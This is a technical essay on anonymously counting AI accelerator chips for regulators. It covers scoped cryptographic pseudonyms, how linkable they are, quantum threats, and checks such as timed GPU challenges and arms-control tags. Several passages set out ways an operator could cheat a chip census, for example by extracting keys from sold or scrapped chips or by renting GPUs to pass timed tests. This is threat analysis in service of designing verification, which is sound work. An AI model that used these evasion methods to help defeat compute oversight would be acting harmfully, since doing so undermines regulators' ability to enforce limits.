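With a weekly scope, a regulator can follow each pseudonym from Monday to Sunday, but the chips have new pseudonyms the next Monday. How much it learns about a chip during the week depends mostly on how often the chip responds. The regulator may still be able to link a chip's old and new pseudonyms, depending on what other information the responses contain.

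### A week of hourly answers

If a chip answers once a week, the regulator records one line for that week with the chip's pseudonym, the time, and any properties the chip reports, such as its model, firmware version and site. The regulator can use 10,000 such lines to count chips by model or site, but it learns nothing about what any chip did during the rest of the week.

If the regulator asks every hour, the pseudonym links 168 lines, and the regulator can date a chip's move between sites to the hour. If the chips behind 512 pseudonyms stop replying in the same hour and resume together with the same new settings, they probably form one cluster, and the regulator has learned its size. Missed replies during the same two hours every night reveal a maintenance schedule. If busy chips reply more slowly, the regulator can also use the delays to roughly track how hard each chip was working.

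Even random absences soon make many chips identifiable. If each of 10,000 chips independently misses 1% of its hourly answers, then over a week about 1,850 chips will miss none, 3,140 will miss exactly one, and 5,000 will miss two or more. More than 4,500 of those 5,000 will have a combination of missed hours that no other chip shares. Anyone with a second record of the same outages, such as a maintenance log with serial numbers, could match these chips' pseudonyms to entries in it. In a real data centre, chips in the same server tend to go down together, so the pattern would often identify a server instead of a single chip.

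The count doesn't require any of this. A regulator worried that chips will leave right after the census could hold it at an unannounced time in the week.

### Matching old pseudonyms to new ones

Each chip's pseudonym changes every week, and nobody can calculate which new pseudonym belongs to which old one. But if the fleet contains only one chip of an old model, the regulator will still recognise it each week by its model.

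The *n* chips fall into *m* classes, each containing chips with the same stated properties. Within each class, the regulator pairs last week's pseudonyms with this week's at random. In a class of three chips, there are six possible pairings. One matches all three chips correctly, three match exactly one, and two match none. The six pairings contain six correct matches in total, an average of one per pairing.

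The average is one for a class of any size. In a class of *s* chips, each old pseudonym has a 1 in *s* chance of getting the right partner, and there are *s* of them, so the expected number of correct matches is *s* · (1/*s*) = 1. Adding up the classes gives

expected correct matches = *m*.

Two models, five firmware versions and five sites give up to 50 classes. If 10,000 chips fill all 50, the regulator can expect 50 correct links, or 0.5% of the fleet. If the chips also disclose their exact firmware build and driver settings, splitting the fleet into 4,000 classes, the regulator can expect 4,000 correct links, or 40%. A better pairing method would not help, because every pairing within a class is equally likely to be correct.

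The linked share, *m*/*n*, is one divided by the average class size, so an operator that wants to keep it below 1% needs more than 100 chips per class on average. This is hard for small operators. If a company had 200 chips in 50 classes, the same questions that link 0.5% of the larger fleet would link 25% of its chips every week.

The measure is an average, so it doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread among chips. With 50 classes of 200 chips, the regulator gets about 50 links right but can't tell which, because each guess has only a 1 in 200 chance of being correct. If 49 chips are each alone in a class and the other 9,951 share one, the expected number of correct links is again 50, but the regulator knows that 49 of its links are correct and can follow those chips for as long as they stay alone in their classes.

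A technical report by ETSI (2018), the European telecommunications standards body, lists two measures of anonymity for systems with changing pseudonyms, the effective anonymity set size and the degree of anonymity. Both are based on entropy, the attacker's uncertainty in bits. For a chip in a class of *s*, the entropy is log₂ *s*, and the degree of anonymity divides this by the largest possible value, here log₂ 10,000. The fleet with 50 equal classes scores 0.58 and the lopsided one scores 0.99, even though 49 of the lopsided fleet's chips have no anonymity. An operator should therefore also check its smallest classes before it agrees to state a property.

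A regulator can also learn about a class of chips as a whole. If 200 chips of one model leave site A and 200 of that model appear at site B, the regulator can infer the transfer without linking any individual pseudonyms.

One easily overlooked property is the issuer's key behind a chip's credential, which divides the fleet just as a stated model does. If a chipmaker used a new key every quarter, three years of purchases could split each of the 50 classes into 12, making 600 classes and 600 expected links. Leung and colleagues point out that linkable signatures also help expose an issuer that marks chips this way, because an honest verifier can count the different pseudonyms under each key and notice a key with unusually few.

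### Arrivals, departures and timing

The result of *m* correct links assumes that every chip answers in both weeks, that each chip's properties stay the same, and that the regulator has no other clue.

Ordinary turnover makes linking harder. If 20 chips leave a class of 200 and 20 similar ones arrive, only 180 true pairs remain. The regulator has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing each pair correctly, so it can expect 0.9 correct matches instead of 1. Even if a class contains only one chip, that chip may be an identical replacement for last week's.

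A change in a chip's properties can let the regulator single it out. If one chip in a class of 200 updates its firmware before the others, it becomes the only member of a new class, and the regulator can follow it from then on. Updating in large batches protects the operator, since a class of 200 chips that all update together stays the same size, but engineers usually prefer to try new firmware on a few machines first.

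The time of an answer can help the regulator link chips more than any stated property does. Suppose the census runs for three days, or 4,320 minutes, and the operator's software works through the fleet in the same order every week, so that each chip always answers in the same minute. If the 10,000 chips are spread over those minutes at random, about 3,890 minutes have at least one answer. This gives about 3,890 classes from timing alone, and the regulator can link 39% of the fleet. If the chips also fall into the 50 classes above, independently of the order, the number of classes rises to about 9,770 and the regulator can link about 98%.

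The remedy takes little extra work because the operator's server already relays the answers. It can collect them, shuffle them and send them as one batch at the end of the window. This also removes each chip's network address, which could otherwise identify the chip as well as a serial number would. However, batching doesn't work for a regulator that relies on short deadlines for individual answers.

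Frequent answers can also help the regulator link old pseudonyms to new ones when they change. Suppose the regulator asks every hour, the pseudonyms change at midnight on Sunday, and one server with eight chips is off from 22:00 that night to 05:00 on Monday. Eight old pseudonyms stop answering before midnight, and eight new ones start five hours later than the rest. The regulator can then narrow these chips down to a group of eight in a fleet of 10,000. If it asked only once a week, at a random time, it would see nothing unusual.

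### What studies of cars have found

Researchers have not tested this on fleets of accelerators, but they have studied the same problem in cars for two decades. Connected cars broadcast their position in short messages called beacons, which help other cars avoid collisions. They sign the beacons under pseudonyms, which they change regularly so that nobody can track the cars.

In a 2010 study, Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues, in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks*, tested how well this works against an attacker who hears every beacon in an area. They simulated between 25 and 250 cars on one square kilometre of central Boston for 1,000 seconds. The attacker used a method from aircraft surveillance called multi-hypothesis tracking:

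1. From a car's recent positions and speed, the program predicts where the car will be at the next beacon.
2. It compares the prediction with every new beacon nearby and calculates how likely each possible assignment is.
3. It keeps the most likely combination for all the cars, corrects its estimates and repeats the process.

When the cars sent at least one beacon per second, the program followed the average car correctly for about 800 of the 1,000 seconds, even when every beacon used a new pseudonym. In denser traffic, this fell to about 700 seconds. Almost all the mistakes happened at intersections, where the paths of several cars crossed. When the cars kept each pseudonym for four seconds or longer, tracking was almost perfect because the program had to guess less often.

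The program performed much worse when beacons were two or more seconds apart, or when the reported positions had random errors of one or two metres. Wiedersheim and colleagues doubt that either would weaken the attack in practice. Collision warnings need frequent and exact positions, and real satellite-positioning errors change slowly, so they mostly cancel out when the program compares one position with the next.

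Later results are more mixed. *Mix-zones* are areas where cars encrypt their beacons and change pseudonyms together, so that an eavesdropper sees only which pseudonyms go in and which come out. In *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks*, Khodaei and Papadimitratos (2020) built an algorithm that links pseudonyms across such a zone. They stress that the protection depends heavily on the zone's geometry, how the vehicles move, how many there are, and when they arrive.

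Escher, Sontowski and colleagues simulated realistic city traffic in Luxembourg and attacked the pseudonym-changing scheme that a European platform for connected vehicles recommends. Using only simple traffic statistics, they found pseudonyms harder to link than earlier work had suggested. Their simulated attacker was much less sophisticated than the one in Boston, so the two results do not contradict each other.

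*Connected Vehicles*, a paper from the Black Hat security conference, considers an attacker with a limited budget. Two listening stations on a campus were enough to tell with 78% accuracy whether a security guard's car was in the residential or the business area. This is a modest result, since random guessing would be right half the time. The paper concludes that pseudonyms can't prevent all tracking but are still an important defence.

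### What carries over to racks of chips

The success rates do not apply to chips. The Boston attacker relied on motion, because a car's position almost determines its position a second later. A chip in a rack does not move, and thousands of others share its site. Answers a week apart also give an attacker far less information than answers a second apart.

But staying in one place also makes a chip easier to track. A car's position helps identify it only for a moment, and an observer may confuse several cars once they have passed through the same junction. A chip may stay in the same slot for five years. If its answers reveal the rack, the slot or the server's own certificate, they identify the chip every week, and changing its pseudonym can't prevent this.

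Chips can also have something like a trajectory if they report numbers that change predictably. If attestations included operating hours, for example, a chip that reported 8,412 hours one week and ran without a break would report 8,580 the next, and few others in the fleet would report the same number. Counts of restarts or corrected memory errors would allow similar predictions. A tracking program like the one in Boston would need little modification to follow chips by these numbers, so an anonymous count has to leave them out or round them heavily.

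The effect of crowds does carry over. Cars are safest when many similar ones change pseudonyms in the same place at the same time. How to arrange this for vehicles is debated, and *Evaluating On-demand Pseudonym Acquisition Policies in Vehicular Communication Systems* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2016) calls it an open question whether each car should decide how long its pseudonyms last. In a chip census, the shared scope makes all the chips change at the same moment, so each epoch boundary acts as a mix-zone for the whole fleet. In the Boston simulation, by contrast, each car changed at a slightly different time.

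### Recorded answers and future computers

All of this assumes that the regulator can't calculate discrete logarithms, as a large quantum computer could. Patton (2026) says such machines may arrive as early as 2029, in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, slides for the IETF group that works on anonymous tokens. A participant at an April 2025 meeting estimated that they were more than five years away, barring an amazing breakthrough, according to minutes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web (W3C's *[MINUTES] Data Integrity 2025-04-04* (2025)).

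If each chip has a single secret, an attacker who finds it can compute the chip's pseudonym for every week and every verifier. In the toy group, the attacker finds that the week 1 pseudonym, 18, is the third power of the week 1 base, 4, so *f* is 3. The attacker then raises the week 2 base, 9, to the third power and finds the result, 16, on the week 2 list. For a fleet of 10,000 chips, 10,000 discrete logarithms would link all 2.6 million pseudonyms from five years of weekly counts.

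Under the original DAA scheme, the attacker could also identify the chips from the issuer's enrolment records, which contain pseudonyms made with the same *f*. The masked commitment in the BBS draft hides the secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

Patton explains that the attacker takes the discrete logarithm of each rate-limited tag that the IETF group considered and inverts it to get *f + i*, the secret plus a small counter. In the toy group, the tags 3 and 18 under base 4 give 3 and 4. Two values that differ by less than the limit almost certainly come from the same credential, because two random secrets in a realistic group would practically never be so close.

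Someone who obtained a quantum computer could also forge credentials for chips that don't exist, but only from then on. A count made earlier, say in 2027, would still be correct, and regulators could switch to new signatures in time. But operators can't take back answers that a regulator has already stored. The regulator could delete its lists after each count, but the operator couldn't check that it had. Greg Bernstein, who co-wrote the BBS draft, told a W3C meeting that earlier pseudonym systems had not considered lasting unlinkability.

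### Hiding the secret in a polynomial

To limit what a verifier can learn, the BBS draft uses a list of *N* secrets as the coefficients of a polynomial. Evaluating the polynomial at *h*, a hash of the scope string, gives the exponent in the chip's pseudonym. A quantum computer that breaks the pseudonym recovers only this exponent, which is one point on a curve with *N* unknown coefficients.

With *N* = 2, the exponent is *f₀ + f₁·h* and the curve is a straight line. Suppose one chip has the secrets 3 and 4, another has 7 and 2, and three scopes hash to 6, 1 and 3. Working modulo 11 as before, the attacker can recover these exponents:

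| Scope | *h* | First chip | Second chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Week 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

After two weeks, the attacker has learned nothing about which values belong together, because one line passes through 5 and 7 and another passes through 5 and 9. The third week's list shows that 5 belongs with 7, since the line through them predicts 4 for that week, which is on the list, while the line through 5 and 9 predicts 3, which is not.

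By the same algebra, if a chip chooses its *N* secrets at random, its exponents in any *N* scopes with different hashes are independent random numbers, exactly as if they came from *N* different chips. With one more exponent, the attacker can test whether they all came from the same chip.

Kalos and Bernstein state the limit in two slightly different ways. They first say that pseudonyms stay unlinkable if *N* is greater than *M*, the number of pseudonyms that colluding verifiers have gathered. They then say that a holder can use up to *N* scopes, which would make *M* = *N* safe as well. The algebra supports the second version for the pseudonyms taken alone, but the draft does not yet prove either version. Until a proof appears, a designer should follow the stricter version, which requires only one more secret.

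The secrets also have to be independent. A chip that calculated all of them from one short seed would save memory, but its protection would then depend on nobody being able to break the calculation.

### How many secrets five years would take

Weekly scopes for five years produce about 260 pseudonyms for one regulator, so the stricter rule calls for 261 secrets. The proof grows with the list. According to the draft's format, it consists of three curve points, four numbers and one further number for each hidden value. With the draft's standard curve, a point takes 48 bytes and a number takes 32. The hidden values are the secrets and the random mask from enrolment, so a proof with *N* secrets takes

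3 · 48 + 4 · 32 + 32 · (*N* + 1) = 304 + 32*N* bytes.

The table assumes that the chip hides no other messages. It leaves out the pseudonym itself, which takes another 48 bytes.

| How long the chip keeps its secrets | Weekly pseudonyms | Secrets | Length of each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 13 | 14 | 752 bytes |
| 1 year | 52 | 53 | 2,000 bytes |
| 5 years | 260 | 261 | 8,656 bytes |

A proof with a single secret takes 336 bytes, so five years of protection make each answer about 26 times as long. This is still very little for a data centre. A weekly count of 10,000 chips would come to about 87 megabytes, and five years of counts to about 23 gigabytes.

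Calculation time also grows with the length of the list. W3C's *[MINUTES] Data Integrity 2025-05-16* (2025) records tests with 1,000 secrets, which Bernstein ran in unoptimised JavaScript on a laptop. The holder needed about five seconds for each proof and the issuer about four seconds for each enrolment. An earlier design without the polynomial took about six seconds longer per proof, whereas evaluating the polynomial took less than a hundredth of a second. If time is proportional to list length, 261 secrets would take roughly 1.3 seconds per proof and one second per enrolment in the same software.

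The W3C group was designing for people with digital documents and thought that about 100 secrets would be enough, partly because some digital driving licences expire after 30 days. A chip census could also use a shorter list if the chips replaced their secrets regularly. With a new credential every January, 53 secrets would be enough, since a new set of random secrets has no relation to the old one. The replacement has to coincide with a change of epoch, and the issuer has to be available every year.

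Every different scope string uses up some of the protection, even if all of them come from the same regulator. A quarterly scope adds 20 pseudonyms per chip over five years. If two regulators each used weekly and quarterly scopes, held one joint count a year, and pooled their records after five years, they would have 565 pseudonyms per chip. The list would need 566 secrets, and each proof would be about 18 kilobytes.

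W3C participants concluded that the holder's software must keep track of its scopes. A chip would need a counter for this, which a hostile verifier could exploit by requesting answers under 300 invented scopes in one afternoon. That would use up five years of protection, and the chip would then have to stop answering or give up lasting unlinkability. This is another reason for chips to accept only scopes from a signed public list.

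The verifier needs to know the length of the list to check the proof, so the length can reveal something about the chip. If most of a fleet uses 261 secrets and 30 older chips use 53, the regulator can tell the two groups apart every week. All the chips that a regulator checks should therefore use lists of the same length.

Going over the limit would not expose a whole fleet at once. The extra point only lets an attacker test whether a particular set of pseudonyms came from the same chip, and 10,000 chips over 262 weeks allow 10,000^262 such sets. Unless someone finds a shortcut, the attacker needs another clue to know which sets to test, and stated properties can provide one. If a chip has been alone in its class for 261 weeks, the attacker already knows which pseudonyms belong to it. A quantum computer could then recover the entire curve and calculate the chip's pseudonym in every other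 scope, including those of regulators to which the chip never stated any unusual property.

Newer designs try to avoid the long proofs. Patton describes one by Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù in which the user commits to the polynomial in a compressed form, so each message stays the same length however high the limit is. The user's work still grows with the limit, and nobody has yet published exact security bounds for the design. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme in which the work of producing one token does not depend on the limit, although some other parameters still grow with it. The scheme's anonymity holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but its protection against forgery does not. The researchers chose this compromise because a scheme that resisted quantum computers in every respect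 would be rather inefficient.

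## Does one pseudonym mean one physical chip?

If a regulator receives 1,000 different pseudonyms in one scope, it knows that 1,000 enrolled keys have signed its requests. The number of keys equals the number of chips only if each chip holds one enrolled key and nobody else has a copy of it. The table shows how the number of pseudonyms in a scope changes when this condition fails.

| What happens | Change in the count |
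|---|---|
| Somebody copies *k* keys out of chips | It rises by at most *k* |
| The issuer certifies *d* different secrets for one chip | The chip counts up to *d* times |
| *v* virtual devices on one chip each get their own key | The chip counts up to *v* times |
| A dishonest issuer certifies keys that belong to no chip | It rises without limit |
| *g* accelerators share one security block | They count as one, so the total is *g* − 1 too low |

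### What a stolen key is worth

Anyone who copies a chip's secret and its credential can use software on an ordinary server to produce the chip's signatures. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted attestation keys from deployed server hardware. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), restates that the company considers such physical attacks out of scope.

A copied key always gives the same scoped pseudonym as the original. If a thief puts the toy secret 3 on 1,000 servers, they all send 18 in week 1, and the count rises by at most one. So if *n* chips answer and thieves hold copies of *k* keys, the regulator sees at most *n + k* different pseudonyms, however many machines the thieves use. The 2016 definition of DAA requires this limit whenever the issuer is honest.

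A stolen key adds nothing if its own chip also answers in that scope, so an operator gains only from the keys of chips that are gone. The smuggler in Malaysia, for example, could have copied the keys of all 2,400 chips before shipping them to China. Software could then have answered correctly for all 2,400 chips every week, though never for more than that, and a second count would not have exposed the scheme.

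With unlinkable signatures, one stolen key would have been enough to sign all 2,400 answers. An intact chip's speed limits how many answers it can give before a deadline, but a thief who copies the key can avoid that limit by using it on any number of servers.

The difference affects how much cheating costs. Suppose, for illustration, that extracting a key costs $5,000 and a smuggled chip sells for $25,000. An operator that sells 300 chips would have to spend $1.5 million on extraction to hide $7.5 million in sales. With unlinkable signatures, it would spend only $5,000, because one extracted key would be enough for all 300 chips.

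As the example shows, the fraud may still be worthwhile. The limit applies to what each theft adds, and an operator with the chips in its own building can commit many thefts, probably at a falling cost once it has the equipment and skill. In the worst case, the count equals the number of enrolled chips that the operator has ever possessed and whose credentials are still valid. Broken chips are a convenient source of keys, since the security block may still work after the rest of the chip has failed. An operator that replaces 50 chips a year could collect 200 spare keys in four years. The issuer should therefore cancel the credentials of scrapped chips and ask to see them.

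Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions as a possible way to identify chips securely, but says their security and feasibility need more research. These circuits derive a value from tiny manufacturing differences, so the chip does not have to store its key while powered off. The chip still needs the key when it signs, and an attacker might read the key then.

Copied keys can also lower a count. Suppose an operator has 1,300 chips but a cap of 1,000, and inspectors demand an answer from every chip. The operator could make the 300 extra chips answer with copies of the other chips' keys. The regulator would receive 1,300 valid answers but only 1,000 distinct pseudonyms, and might attribute the repeats to restarts.

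### Chips that enrol twice

The issuer can limit each chip to one secret at a time because it sees the built-in key and the pseudonym *N_I* at every enrolment. Camenisch adds that if a chip returns with the same *N_I*, the issuer should grant the credential again. Reissuing it doesn't affect the count, because the same *N_I* means the same secret, and two credentials for one secret still give one pseudonym.

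For example, if the issuer's base is 13, the chip with the secret 3 enrols as 12. If the chip presents 12 again after a repair, the issuer can safely renew its credential. If it presents 4, it has changed its secret to 5. If the issuer then gave it a second credential, the chip could show the pseudonyms 18 and 12 in week 1 and be counted twice.

A thief who copies a chip's built-in key can impersonate the chip at enrolment. The issuer still certifies only one secret for that key, so the theft adds at most one pseudonym.

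The limit of one pseudonym per chip fails if the regulator accepts several issuers that don't compare records. A fleet of 10,000 chips enrolled with three national issuers could show 30,000 pseudonyms, even if every issuer followed its own rules.

### An issuer that invents chips

Scoped pseudonyms offer no more protection than unlinkable signatures against a dishonest issuer that certifies invented secrets, because every invented secret is different and every credential is valid. Someone who breaks into an honest issuer and copies its signing key can also certify invented secrets, and the issuer will see nothing unusual in its records. An issuer can also lower a rival's count by refusing to enrol that rival's chips.

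If all operators share a scope, an auditor can compare the number of pseudonyms with the number of chips in the issuer's records. With 100,000 enrolled chips, 100,001 pseudonyms would prove that somebody had created credentials outside the records or certified a chip twice. But if only 97,000 real chips answered in a given week, a forger could add 3,000 false pseudonyms without exceeding the number of chips on record. A dishonest issuer could also add invented chips to its records, so the auditor would need production figures from the factories too.

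Two rival states could each run an issuer and count a chip only if both issuers had signed its secret. Adding a nonexistent chip to the count would then require help from both states. The original DAA scheme doesn't allow this because a chip derives a separate secret for each issuer, so the states would need a scheme in which both issuers sign the same secret.

### Virtual chips and shared keys

Cloud companies often divide a GPU among several customers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists several technologies for this, including Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU. If the resulting virtual devices all sign with the chip's own key, they share one pseudonym and the count stays correct. But if each has its own enrolled key, a chip divided into seven counts as seven chips, and a fleet of 1,000 could be counted as 7,000. To prevent this,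 the issuer should enrol only the key in the physical security block, not keys that the partitioning software creates.

When several accelerators share one key, the regulator undercounts them. If a server with eight accelerators has a single TPM that signs for all of them, the regulator is counting servers, and 1,000 accelerators appear as 125. An operator under a cap would have no reason to correct the undercount. Each accelerator therefore needs its own key, or the certificate has to state how many accelerators the key covers.

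### How stolen keys come to light

Camenisch describes two tests for stolen keys. In one, which is part of every DAA check, the verifier compares the pseudonyms it receives with those that published keys would produce. A key may become public if, for instance, a thief sells it online.

This test takes little computation with a named base. If 1,000 secrets have been published, the verifier needs 1,000 calculations per scope, whatever the size of the fleet. With random bases, it would need 1,000 for every answer, or ten million for 10,000 answers. Camenisch expects the list of stolen keys to be short. Nobody has to vouch for the list, because anyone can check that a published credential is a valid signature on the published secret. But the test misses every key that a thief keeps private, and a dishonest operator would keep its stolen keys private.

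The other test looks for a pseudonym that appears too often, which happens when many machines use the same key. Camenisch leaves the threshold to the verifier's assessment of risk. In a census that asks for one answer per chip, a restart could explain a second answer under the same pseudonym, but it is very unlikely to explain forty.

Repeats only show up if the base stays the same for long enough. Suppose seven machines share a key and each answers on a different day of the same week. If the base changes daily, the regulator sees no repeats, but if it changes weekly, the regulator sees the same pseudonym seven times. Looking for repeats doesn't catch the fraud that would suit an operator best, in which software answers exactly once for each chip the operator has sold.

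A repeated pseudonym is stronger evidence that two chips share a secret when the two answers come from different places. The repeat alone proves only that the same secret produced both answers. The operator may have moved the chip between the answers, or a server at one site may have forwarded the request to the chip at the other. Timing can rule out both explanations. Ansari describes a method in which servers at known locations measure how quickly a chip replies, and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

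Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device that replies within seven milliseconds is at most 1,050 kilometres away, even if it signs instantly. If two servers 3,000 kilometres apart send requests at the same moment, and both receive the same pseudonym within seven milliseconds, no single device can have answered both. At least two devices must hold the key, since nobody can produce a matching signature without it. The regulator still doesn't know which device is the original chip or who made the copy.

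The regulator can reject that pseudonym immediately, but the key will produce a new one next week. Camenisch and colleagues discuss *signature-based revocation*, which bars a key even if nobody has published it. Enhanced Privacy ID, a variant of DAA that Intel has built into its processors, introduced this method. The regulator publishes the rejected pseudonym and its base, here 18 and 4. Every chip that signs later must also prove in zero knowledge that raising 4 to its own secret does not give 18. The chip with the secret 7 can do this, because 4^7 is 8, but no holder of the secret 3 can.

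Each entry on the revocation list requires another proof from every chip, so 50 entries would add 500,000 proofs to a census of 10,000 chips. The chips also have to calculate with the base from an earlier week, so a chip designed to refuse old scopes needs an exception. Revocation excludes the original chip too, until it enrols again with a new secret.

For keys that never appear twice, inspectors can ask to see the chip behind a pseudonym, much like the arms-control idea of a token that must accompany each counted item. Suppose software produced 300 of an operator's 1,000 pseudonyms. The inspectors choose ten pseudonyms at random and connect the corresponding chips to their own equipment, where each chip has to produce the same pseudonym again. The chance that all ten belong to real chips is about 0.7^10, or 3%. The operator reveals where ten chips are that week but nothing about the other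 990 pseudonyms. Ansari rates on-site inspection as already deployable, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring.

### Making every chip work at once

A program with a stolen key lacks an accelerator's speed and memory. A regulator can test for these by sending a different task with each of its 1,000 requests, all at the same moment, and accepting only results that arrive before a deadline.

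Suppose an operator has sold 300 of its 1,000 chips but kept their keys. Each chip needs one second for its task, and the regulator allows 1.2 seconds to cover delays. In that time, the remaining 700 chips can complete at most 840 tasks, even if they share the work perfectly, so the operator will miss at least 160 deadlines. In general, if the deadline is *a* times as long as the fastest available chip needs, *n* chips can pass for at most *a·n*. This limit doesn't depend on keys, so it holds even if the issuer has invented thousands of chips.

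Monfared and colleagues tried out tasks of this kind on two Nvidia GPUs, the T4 and the H100. Their aim was to tell from outside whether a GPU is busy when neither the GPU nor its server is trustworthy. They tested four tasks:

- searching for an input whose hash falls below a target, with a hash function that needs a lot of memory;
- squaring large numbers many times in a row, where each step needs the result of the one before;
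- multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which uses the same circuits as most AI work;
- hashing a random 60-gigabyte block of data that the GPU has to keep in its own memory.

The search depends on luck, so its duration varied widely and the verifier needs many samples. The squaring time was much more predictable. One product of two such matrices needs about 7 × 10^13 operations, which an H100 at full speed could finish in about 0.07 seconds. To let the verifier check the product without repeating the multiplication, Monfared and colleagues used Freivalds' method, which multiplies the matrices by random vectors and compares the results. Five rounds take roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the full product, and a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing, ignoring rounding errors.

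The memory test gave the clearest result. In 550 measurements on an H100, the GPU took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's memory instead of its own. It was also visibly slower to reply when running a language model so large that part of the block no longer fitted. The challenges came at random times within two minutes and used hardly any extra power, whereas the other three tasks ran continuously and used noticeably more. However, the block took up 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory the whole time.

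To count chips this way, the regulator would have to give each one a different block, because otherwise a single chip could answer on behalf of every chip in the fleet. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for only one 60-gigabyte block, so 1,000 quick answers would indicate about 1,000 such chips. A newer accelerator with 192 gigabytes could hold three blocks and might be counted as three chips. The regulator would also have to send 60 terabytes of data to a fleet of 1,000, which takes about 13 hours at 10 gigabits per second.

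Monfared and colleagues offer their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proof. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They also did not challenge a large number of GPUs at once, which a count requires. Without error rates, a regulator can't tell how tight to make the deadline. If 1% of honest chips were late, an honest fleet of 1,000 would miss ten deadlines on average, so the regulator would have to forgive about ten misses from any fleet that size, honest or not.

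Monfared and colleagues also tried to recognise the hardware by its small rounding errors. These errors identify the model of GPU but not the individual unit, so an operator could pass the work to another GPU of the same model, as the team acknowledges. This matters little for their purpose, but it would undermine a count, because an operator that had sold 300 H100s could rent 300 others for a few minutes and forward the tasks to them.

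Timed tests could replace pseudonyms for a rule about total computing power. They need no issuer, and the answers contain no identifier that would let the regulator link them from one test to the next. But they measure capacity at one moment, so all of an operator's sites would have to be tested at the same time. Otherwise, the same chips could do the work for each site in turn. Timed tests also can't show that the chips doing the work are the ones the operator has a licence for. With pseudonyms in a shared scope, sites can answer at any time during the census, and a fast chip counts the same as a slow one.

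Timed tests are therefore better as a check on a pseudonym count. A regulator could collect pseudonyms every week and, a few times a year, demand unannounced timed work under the same pseudonyms. If it tested all operators at the same second, any accelerators a cheating operator might rent would be busy with their own tests. Even if it tested one operator at a time, a cheating operator would have to keep rented accelerators on call all year, which could cost much of what it had earned by selling its own accelerators.

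## How did arms control propose to count weapons without identifying them?

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union relied increasingly on nuclear missiles that could move by road or rail. Each side had reason to limit the other's missiles but didn't want its own tracked, because a missile is easy to destroy once the enemy knows where it is. Researchers proposed counting these weapons with physical tokens, which have much in common with a chip's pseudonym.

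### A ban on untagged weapons

A complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit, because a single sighting proves a violation and there is no legal training, testing or repair to serve as cover. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles, a satellite photograph of one missile doesn't prove a violation, since it may be one of the permitted thousand.

In 1989, Fetter and Garwin proposed in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* that the inspecting state make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, with one tag for each permitted weapon. Any weapon without a tag is then illegal wherever it is found, which turns the numerical limit into a ban on untagged weapons. If a satellite, an inspector or a citizen loyal to the treaty spots even one, that is "prima facie evidence" of a violation.

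Tags also make it useful to inspect one site at a time. Suppose inspectors count thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at a second in June and fifty at a third in December. The state may have 120 missiles, or it may have moved the same fifty around. A regulator has the same problem when it sees 10,000 pseudonyms from 5,000 chips over two weeks. Inspecting every site at once would give the total, but it would take many inspectors and reveal where every missile was at that moment. With tags, inspectors only have to check that each missile they see has a valid tag, without needing to know where the others are.

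Fetter and Garwin give an example in which a state hides 100 untagged missiles in a large deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding each missile there, so a given missile has a 0.2% chance of discovery. The chance that all 100 escape one inspection is 0.998^100, or about 82%. With four inspections a year, the chance that they all escape for two years falls to about 20%. This result does not depend on the size of the legal force.

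The scheme works only if nobody can copy a tag. Fetter and Garwin suggest glitter in a layer of epoxy, which forms a random pattern that is practically impossible to reproduce, or an electronic tag that gives a different secret number at each reading and then erases it. They warn that identical tags, otherwise the simplest way to keep weapons anonymous, are harder to protect. A state could cut open a few, learn the common secret and make as many copies as it liked, just as a thief could if every AI chip held the same key. They propose instead giving each tag its own identity and placing a sealed device or a neutral party between the tags and the inspectors, who learn only whether a tag is valid. A scoped pseudonym hides a unique key's identity without such an intermediary.

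The inspected state also must not be able to move a tag from one weapon to another. If inspectors tagged a tank's fender, the state could unbolt it and attach it to one tank after another, so that each looked tagged on its way to a secret warehouse. A tag on the turret would prevent this, because the turret makes up much of the tank's value and is hard to remove or conceal. For the same reason, the key that represents an accelerator should be inside the accelerator's package rather than on a circuit board that the operator can unplug.

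Inspections have to come at short notice, or the state could remove its untagged weapons first. But a state with something to hide would probably refuse or delay the visit. Fetter and Garwin see a paradox in relying on tags, because the world may then accept only an untagged weapon as proof of cheating, and a cheating state will never let inspectors near one. They expect tags to work mainly by forcing cheating states to behave suspiciously and to build separate secret facilities for storage, testing and repair.

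### A token that stays beside the weapon

Military planners had several objections to attaching tags to missiles. *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (Jordan, 1991) lists those that Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, wanted to overcome. Inspectors would need access to the missile, which is difficult when it sits in a silo or a sealed canister. The tag might interfere with the missile or help an enemy aim at it. Inspectors could also recognise the same missile on later visits, and if they kept finding it at a repair depot, they would learn how reliable it was.

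Sandia's answer was the Buddy Tag, a token about the size of a briefcase that stays near a weapon without touching it. A state receives one token for each weapon it may have, and any token can stand for any weapon. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, adapted the idea to nuclear warheads. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

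1. The inspecting state names a site. From then on, no warhead or tag may enter or leave it.
2. The inspected state sets out the site's tags and switches them on. The time limit is too short to bring in tags from another site.
3. While the inspectors travel, which may take a day or two, satellites or monitors at the gates check that nobody removes any warheads.
4. The inspectors check each tag's unique mark and its seals, and read a light that shows whether the tag has moved.
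5. They count the warheads by sight, without touching them, and look into other rooms large enough to hold one.
6. If they find more warheads than valid tags, the state has broken the treaty.

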